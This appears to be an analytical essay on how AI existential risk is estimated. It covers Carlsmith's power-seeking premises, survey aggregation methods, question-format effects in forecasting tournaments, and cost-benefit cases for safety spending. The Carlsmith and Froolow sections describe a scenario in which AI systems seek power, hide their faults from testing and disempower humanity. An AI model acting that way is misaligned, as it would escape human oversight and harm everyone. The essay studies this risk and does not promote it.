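METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. This is evidence of a strong feedback loop, but it does not show that r is above 1, because Anthropic was still adding staff and chips during that period and r describes what would happen if it stopped adding them.

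## Carlsmith's risk estimate: multiplying uncertain probabilities

Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra had used, made the best-known attempt to calculate the chance that people will lose control of AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split the argument for catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get a risk of about 5% by 2070. A year later, an essayist writing as Froolow used survey answers in a similar calculation and reported a risk of 1.6%. The ordinary average of Froolow's results was almost 10%, so the reported figure was low mostly because Froolow used a different kind of average.

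### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system that plans ahead would have a reason to gain power and to stop people from taking it back. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of any future humanity could realistically have. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

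| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
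| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% because he expected ordinary testing to expose many faults before deployment, unless a system was hiding them. For the fourth, he expected smaller incidents to give some warning first. He also thought people might still regain control after a disaster that did a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

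Carlsmith called his numbers "unstable". Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises in the report. Reviewers who estimated probabilities for the same six premises also disagreed widely, with a median of about 9%. A group of professional-standard forecasters later estimated 1%.

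Carlsmith's estimate can be too low by at most a factor of 19, which would require all six premises to be certain. Raising only the third or the fifth premise to 100% would multiply the total by 2.5, to 13%, and raising any other single premise would increase it by less. The estimate could be too high by a much larger factor, because if any one premise is a million times less likely than he thought, the catastrophe is also a million times less likely.

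Timelines affect this calculation mainly through the first premise. Someone who expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 would give that premise a probability close to 100%, which raises the total only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Treating the second premise as certain too gives 9.9%, close to Carlsmith's revised figure. Moving the expected date by decades therefore changes this estimate by less than a factor of two, unless an earlier date also makes the later premises more likely.

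### Froolow's survey

Froolow, who has a background in health economics, wrote *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) for a contest in which the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI) was invented, and treated an estimate below 3% as a major change.

The contest assumed that AGI would be invented, so Froolow dropped Carlsmith's first premise. Froolow also added a step to exclude disasters that people cause on purpose, then surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert.

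| Step, given the steps before it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets access to inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
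| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The volunteers disagreed most about whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. They were a small group from websites where many readers already worry about AI, so their views are weak evidence of the true risk. Their views still help show how much the result depends on how an analyst combines them.

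Froolow thought that multiplying averages hid the uncertainty at each step. The essay's simulation instead picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each result represents a possible world with its own level of risk. About 51% of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

Many results are low because high probabilities at some steps cannot make up for a low one at another. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and a sixth at 100% multiply to 1.3%.

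### Two kinds of average

The arithmetic mean of the probabilities in Froolow's 5,000 worlds was 9.65%. The headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of their odds. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25.

A simpler example shows how far the two means can diverge. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 20% or 0.02%. The arithmetic mean is

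(20% + 0.02%) / 2 = 10%

and the geometric mean of the probabilities is

√(0.2 × 0.0002) = 0.6%

Using odds instead gives 0.7%. The next table changes one of the two worlds at a time.

| Risk in the two worlds | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.02% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 20% and 0.00002% | 10% | 0.02% |
| 40% and 0.02% | 20% | 0.9% |

Cutting the risk in the safer world a thousandfold leaves the arithmetic mean at 10% but divides the geometric mean by about 32. Doubling the risk in the dangerous world adds far more danger than that cut removes. It doubles the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean by less than 50%.

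Expected harm depends on the arithmetic mean. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the dangerous world contributes 800 million expected deaths (half of 20% of eight billion) and the safer one 0.8 million. The total is about 801 million, or 10% of eight billion. Someone who used the geometric mean would expect about 51 million deaths, which is too low by a factor of 16.

A commenter on Froolow's essay made the same point with a bet. You win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the arithmetic mean is 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds implies a 9% chance, so anyone relying on it would wrongly refuse the bet.

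The geometric mean of odds is often a good way to combine several people's estimates of the same probability when they rely on similar evidence. Another commenter cited two large tests in which it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. It is sensitive to the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, which barely affects an arithmetic mean. It also describes a typical world better when the possible risks span several orders of magnitude. But the same commenter preferred the arithmetic mean for models that make incompatible assumptions, since only one of them can be right. Froolow replied to critics that the preference for the geometric mean was weak and that the spread of results mattered more than any average.

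The spread can matter for planning. Froolow compared it to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of an electrical fire, then learning that one local electrician's houses have a 50% risk and all the others 1%. It would be worth finding out who wired the house, because the owner should replace the wiring if the risk is 50% and do very little if it is 1%. Research that showed whether AI risk was high or low could be very valuable for the same reason. If Froolow's low-risk worlds are ruled out, the average risk in the rest is between about 17% and 20%.

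This use depends on why the worlds differ. If respondents disagree about a fact that nobody can change, such as how hard alignment is, some worlds may be safe whatever people do. But they may instead disagree about how careful developers will be, which safety work could influence. The survey does not separate the two, so a large share of low-risk worlds does not show that safety work has little value.

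### Why uncertainty seems to reduce risk

Froolow borrowed the sampling method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. They wanted to know how likely it is that humans are alone in the galaxy. That probability depends on the share of possible galaxies with no other civilisation, so finding many very low results answered their question. The probability of an AI catastrophe is an average over possible worlds, so it can't be calculated by counting the worlds where the risk is low.

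If the steps are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however uncertain each step is. Modellers who later built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument kept his probabilities as medians and widened the uncertainty around them. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed.

Whether more uncertainty raises or lowers the median risk also depends on how the analyst phrases the argument. It lowers the median risk when the argument is a chain of steps that must all happen for catastrophe. If the steps must instead all happen for survival, more uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival and so raises the median risk. Being less sure of the inputs cannot by itself make the world both safer and more dangerous, so the difference comes from the phrasing.

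### Mixing different people's answers

Even the arithmetic mean depends on whether the steps are independent. The simulation could combine one person's answer about alignment with another's answer about containment. But someone who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about all of them because of how they expect AI to develop.

One reader imagined two experts, one who gives 10% at every step and one who gives 99%. Multiplied over six steps, their estimates come to one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation instead picks one of the two experts' answers at random for each step, the arithmetic mean falls to 2.6%, because most combinations include at least two or three of the low answers. The geometric mean of the odds then gives 0.1%.

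Froolow found only modest correlations in the real survey and later compared the two approaches. The table shows the results alongside the original product.

| How the survey answers are combined | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Mix answers between people, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
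| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers between people, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

The same answers give risks that differ by a factor of almost twelve, depending on how they are combined. Mixing people's answers nearly halves the arithmetic mean, and switching to a geometric mean cuts the result by a further factor of six. Froolow did not think the effect of mixing was large enough to undermine the argument, given the uncertainty in the inputs, but it does matter to anyone using the arithmetic mean.

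The first row also uses geometric means of odds, but takes them before multiplying. Suppose there are two steps, and at each step half the respondents answer 1% and half answer 99%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 50% at each step, so the product is 25%. Multiplying the answers first gives four combinations: 0.01%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 98%. Their arithmetic mean is also 25%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 2.6%.

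A few very low answers greatly reduced the headline estimate. When Froolow removed the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. An estimate this sensitive to a few answers is weak evidence about the risk itself, especially since some respondents may have spent only minutes on the survey.

### A million times too high, ten times too low

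A 10% risk estimate can be at most ten times too low, but it can be a million or more times too high. This asymmetry doesn't by itself mean that the true risk is probably far smaller, or that the estimate should fall a long way.

How far the estimate should fall depends mainly on how likely the lower figure is to be right. Suppose someone who estimates 10% comes to think there is an even chance that the true risk is a million times lower. Their new estimate is 5%, and it would still be 5% if the true risk might be a billion times lower. They would have to be 90% sure of the lower figure to bring the estimate down to 1%, and 99% sure to bring it down to 0.1%.

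A small chance that the risk is much higher changes an estimate more than a small chance that it is much lower. Giving a 10% chance to near-certain catastrophe and a 90% chance to the original estimate of 10% raises the overall estimate to about 19%. So the possibility of a millionfold overestimate is a weak objection to a moderate estimate of AI risk unless there is good reason to believe the much lower number is correct.

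### When the solution comes first

Carlsmith's chain doesn't model when events happen, apart from its 2070 deadline. In a second essay, Froolow argued that it therefore ignores which event comes first. In Froolow's model, AI can no longer cause a catastrophe once researchers have found a reliable way to align it or an unrelated disaster has happened.

Froolow built a simulation that drew dates for each of these events, mostly from the same survey, and recorded which came first. The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that used only these medians would always put the solution after the catastrophe. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and including the full range of dates cut the risk from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. Froolow kept the probabilities of the steps fixed,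 so the reduction came from the new structure. The total risk to humanity fell by less, because the risk from other disasters in the model, such as nuclear war, rose.

Dates matter more in this version, but moving the invention of AGI 46 years earlier, from 2070 to 2024, only roughly doubled the risk. The risk rose because researchers had less time to solve alignment. The simulation assumes that alignment is a single breakthrough that removes the danger completely and that time is the main thing researchers need. If they are limited more by money or expertise, a later date might help less.

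### Whether a chain understates the risk

Yudkowsky has long criticised what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is dividing a conclusion into many stages and multiplying their probabilities to get a small number. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so adding stages lowers the result even when the evidence has not changed. Errors that look modest at each stage can also compound into a large one. For example, estimating 60% at each of six stages when the right figure is 80% gives a total of 5% instead of 26%, which is more than five times too low.

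Defenders of the method point out that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but it is a mistake to estimate a later stage without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, applies only to a world where AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite earlier warnings. People in that world would have learned that their precautions were failing, so an estimate made from today's safer position may be too low.

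Carlsmith anticipated this criticism and tried a version with only three premises. He gave 65% to the AI being possible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to disempowerment on a catastrophic scale, which again multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was used to his original numbers. Froolow also merged some of the survey's steps, which left fewer worlds with very low risk but changed the geometric mean little.

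A chain of premises can also miss other routes to the same outcome. People might build dangerous AI out of curiosity without strong incentives, or an AI might gain power by legal and apparently helpful means without first causing a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith therefore treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but considered that figure much too low, even with a point or two added. He has argued that catastrophe is the default and that several things must all go right to prevent it.

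That approach can overstate the risk for the same reason. A list of conditions for survival leaves out the ways people might survive without meeting all of them, and multiplying low probabilities for each condition makes disaster look nearly certain. One of Froolow's critics, who thought the original survey was biased towards low estimates, expected a survey based on such a list to be just as biased towards high ones. A fair estimate would give some weight to both kinds of list.

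### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Changing the probabilities in a chain, or even its structure, doesn't rule out a mistake that nobody has noticed. Carlsmith had two general doubts of this kind. His scenario felt to him like a very specific vision of the future, and such visions are usually wrong. He also knew that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

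Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory behind it may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculation may contain an error. The chance that the argument is sound is approximately

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

They cite evidence from other fields that these failures are common. Under one statistical model, between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample from two leading journals, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

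A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory shows how this affects very small risks. It put the chance of producing a particle that could destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the study had calculated. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be around to notice. In their corrected analysis, the risk was still tiny.

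For AI, this correction most affects confident claims that the risk is low. Suppose a sceptic calculates that the risk is one in a million, but accepts a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% risk if it is. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be about 0.05%, or 500 times the calculated figure. Similarly, any doubt about an argument that catastrophe is almost certain should lower that estimate.

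Doubt about Carlsmith's argument could raise or lower his 5% estimate. If there is an even chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and the risk is zero if it is, the overall estimate falls to 2.6%. If there is the same even chance of a flaw, but the flaw is that he left out other routes to catastrophe and the risk is really 20%, the estimate rises to 12.6%. In these examples his estimate changes by a factor of about two, compared with 500 for the sceptic.

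The same correction makes the earlier two-world example much less sensitive to the risk in the safer world. Suppose the argument for the low figure has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk in that world is 20%. The low figure then becomes about 0.2%, whether it started at 0.02% or a thousand times lower. The geometric mean is about 2% in both cases, and the arithmetic mean is still 10%.

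## Surveys of extinction risk: answers that depend on the question format

Carlsmith built his estimate from separate premises, whereas surveys ask people directly how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The answer can depend more on the question's format than on who answers it. In one experiment, the median answer among college graduates was 2% when they were asked for a percentage and one in 30 million when they were asked for odds, which differ by a factor of 600,000.

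### The tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose spending forecasts for Cotra's model were too low, also estimated the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, usually over periods of up to two years. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other large risks.

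Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' answers. The table shows the median estimates.

| Extinction by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| From AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| From nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups differed most on AI in percentage points. As a ratio, their disagreement about extinction was almost as large for nuclear war as for AI. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the gap may come from differing general views of how fragile humanity is.

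Individual answers differed far more than the medians did. The middle 90% of non-zero answers on AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of almost 400,000. Seven people answered exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that most of the zeros across the tournament's extinction questions came from superforecasters, who presumably meant "astronomically low".

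Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, especially on long-range questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

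The setting may also have discouraged participants from changing their minds. They described working with mostly anonymous teammates and waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The groups also came from different social circles, since 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, where AI risk is a common topic.

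### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities. These included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of each risk by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

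| Median answer for 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Taken literally, the odds imply that a random newborn is more likely to become president than humanity is to die out by 2100.

The follow-up both changed the format and added examples, so it can't show which change lowered the answers. One reader of the results suspected the examples, especially those of very rare events. Another thought the odds format alone would have an effect, because people mostly see odds in lotteries and percentages in closer contests such as elections. A cleaner test would show one group the rare events as percentages and another group common events, such as a die roll, as odds.

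A request for a percentage may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and someone who thinks a risk is tiny may write 1% because it feels low. A list of freak events may lead the same person to give a number that is far too low. Someone who thought each format equally likely to give the right answer would put the risk from AI at 1%, though both formats could give wrong answers.

### Two descriptions of full automation

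Question wording affects AI researchers' answers too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey's forecasts were 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The first question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second was when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents were told to consider what was feasible, not what companies would adopt. An occupation is arguably a collection of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. But the median forecast, counted from 2023, was 24 years for tasks and 93 for occupations. Respondents gave a 10% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2027 and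 the second by 2037, which were 4 and 14 years away. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore made both waits three to four times as long.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the tasks and occupations questions drew different answers. Before the occupations question, respondents had estimated automation dates for four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they thought machines would take over last, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. Only the tasks question told them to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. Some may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations".

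A simpler change in format doubled the forecast time to the tasks milestone. Researchers who were asked for the year by which the milestone had a given chance of being reached put the 50% point 17 years away. Those who were asked for the chance of reaching it by fixed years put that point 34 years away.

The survey's questions about extinction produced a smaller inconsistency. The median researcher put a 5% chance on AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. A different group gave 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the first question left the median at 5%. All these answers were percentages, so their agreement is little evidence of how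 researchers would have answered if asked for odds.

The institute had a similar problem with a 2025 survey of AI experts. It asked what share of the panel would pick "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose that description would give the same answer as someone for whom 23% was only a best guess. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

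### Whether trained forecasters do better

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the odds effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about their views carefully and superforecasters are used to using probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, and took this as a sign that examples of rare events would not lower those estimates drastically.

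One critic supposed that asking for odds would lower superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, much less than it lowered the public's. Their median estimates of extinction risk from AI would then be about one in 260,000 for superforecasters and one in 330,000 for experts. The experiment included neither group, so it cannot rule this out.

The tournament's short-range questions offer some evidence of skill. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the scores. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The public did much worse, scoring 1.8 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy. However, individual participants did not beat either a formula that assumed no change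 or one that extended the current trend.

Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI did so that July. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. This is a reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress, but a weaker reason to trust them more on extinction, because earlier AI raises the risk much less if the later steps in a chain like Carlsmith's remain unlikely.

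Accuracy on the 38 questions did not correlate with beliefs about long-term risk either. Even a perfect short-term record would be little evidence of someone's skill with very small probabilities. If independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, it takes about 300 of them to have a 95% chance that at least one happens. At 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. A forecaster who says 1% and one who says one in a million will get nearly the same score on a few dozen events that don't occur. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but there are too few to test skill with such small probabilities.

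### What survives the change of format

One result held after the switch to odds. The table shows each group's median for extinction caused by AI divided by its median for extinction from any cause.

| Group and format | AI as a share of total extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Domain experts, percentages | 50% |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 38% |
| Public, percentages | 40% |
| Public, odds | 50% |

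The shares are rough, because medians don't add up the way the risks themselves do. Even so, when the public's estimates changed by almost six orders of magnitude, AI's share moved only from 40% to 50%. The format seems to have lowered the estimates by a similar factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

The experts and superforecasters also both considered extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Agreement is weaker lower down the list. Superforecasters considered extinction from nuclear war seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 30 times the risk from nuclear war, though his estimates also covered the permanent collapse of civilisation.

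Agreement that the risk is too large to ignore does not survive errors of several orders of magnitude. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a one-in-30-million chance means about 270. The higher probability would justify far more spending on prevention.

The public's answer in odds, one in 30 million, is still very hard to defend. Suppose there is even a one in 1,000 chance that the argument for it is wrong, and that the risk would then be 1%. The correction that Ord and colleagues proposed would raise the estimate to at least one in 100,000, which is 300 times as high, but not back to 2%.

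Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject both figures as a basis for policy. They argue that extinction by AI is too unlike any past event for statistics to help, and that no theory is good enough to derive its probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that researchers have enough data to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, though not whether people could deflect one. For AI, researchers lack even the data to estimate how often the danger arises. If a ranking of dangers stays the same when the question format changes, it may therefore show only that people share an impression of which danger is worst.

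### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability also hides how much the person giving it knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes reporting three numbers that add up to one. C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. From these he calculates

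Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

For example, a die might have one side with a star (C = 1/6), two blank sides (N = 2/6) and three hidden sides (I = 3/6). The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could have stars too. The probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides.

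Lohn applies this to a later Forecasting Research Institute study, in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. He shows that the two groups could hold the same Belief.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of catastrophe (C) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Certain of no catastrophe (N) | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance (I) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
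| Plausibility | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.25 |

In this example, the groups agree on the evidence for catastrophe. The 250-fold gap comes entirely from the sceptics' greater confidence in the evidence against it. Lohn chose the numbers to show what is possible, and he thinks the real groups probably differed on both kinds of evidence. Concerned participants cited cases of more intelligent species driving others extinct, whereas sceptics expected sweeping changes to be slow.

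The example also shows that a stated probability may have little support. If C for the concerned group were ten times smaller, the probability would fall from 25% to about 3%, but the Plausibility would stay at 0.9985. Lohn admits that experts would still have to guess these numbers and have had less practice with them than with probabilities. A Belief of 0.0005 could be as sensitive to the question's format as any percentage.

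Analysts must also choose how to combine experts' answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 32%. If the rest is belief that no catastrophe will happen, the combined figure is 3% or 4%, depending on how the analyst treats their disagreement. Lohn advises analysts to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. Without an answer about the evidence against, an analyst cannot tell whether the remaining 80% or 85% means "it won't happen" or "I don't know".

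## Cost-benefit analysis for people alive today

Estimates of extinction risk differ by many orders of magnitude, but a government can decide whether to fund a safety programme without choosing between them. It only needs to know whether the programme lowers the risk by more than a break-even amount. For a cheap programme, that amount is tiny even if the government considers only its own living citizens. The same method gives much weaker support to very large programmes. It can also count against delaying AI, because AI might greatly lengthen the lives of people alive today.

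### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

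At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. That is more than 100 times the country's yearly output, so nobody could ever pay it. The total is useful only for pricing small changes in risk. The break-even probability is

cost of the programme / (number of people × value of a statistical life)

A programme costing $34 billion breaks even if it lowers each American's risk of death by one in 100,000, because each would pay $100 for a reduction in risk worth $100. Suppose officials believe the programme lowers the chance of everyone's death by one in 1,000. The table shows what the programme is worth if they are wrong.

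| Overestimate | True reduction in risk | Value to Americans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 10 times | 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion |
| 100 times | 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion |
| 1,000 times | 1 in a million | $3.4 billion |
| A million times | 1 in a billion | $3.4 million |

The programme just breaks even with a hundredfold error and fails badly with a millionfold one. To break even with a millionfold error, it could cost no more than $3.4 million. Errors in the value of life matter much less. Across the Department of Transportation's range of values, the break-even probability varies only from one in 70,000 to one in 165,000.

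If the chance of extinction from AI were one in 30 million, the public's median estimate when asked for odds, a programme to reduce that risk would be worth at most about $113 million to Americans, even if it removed the risk entirely.

### What ordinary government rules imply

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply these rules to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the combined risk is constant over time, it is about 1.85% a decade. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

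Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the programme would save 181,500 American lives on average. The table compares their cautious assumptions with the ones they consider more reasonable.

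| | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount on future benefits | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |
| Break-even reduction | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 4,000 |

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so even in the cautious version, the benefit to them alone would exceed the cost. But that version would fail if the programme were half as effective as assumed. The other version would still hold after a tenfold error, but not a hundredfold one.

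The AI part has more room for error. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance would cost at most $10 billion. On the cautious assumptions, that spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1% a decade, so the spending would have to eliminate only about 1/700 of that risk.

### How much is worth spending

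Some programmes can pass this test without showing how large the total budget should be. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tries to calculate the best amount. His model has a single moment of danger, ten years away in the main case. Until then, people spend a share s of GDP each year on safety, which leaves a risk of

δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(s × T)]

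Here δ is the risk without spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and T is the number of years. Effectiveness, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. He values a life at $10 million and leaves out future generations.

The best amount to spend in this case is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which by Jones's figures killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. The table shows the results of changing one of Jones's inputs at a time.

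| Input and main value | Lower value: best spending | Higher value: best spending |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5%: 8.3% of GDP | 2%: 23.2% |
| Part that money can remove (50%) | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Effectiveness of a year's GDP (50%) | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
| Years until the danger (10) | 5 years: 16.9% | 20 years: 10.2% |

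Adding a future population as large as today's raises the figure to 29.5%. Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges around the main values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

These sums look too large given the assumed value of life. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones's equation measures the benefit in years of consumption but compares it with one year's spending, although people pay for ten.

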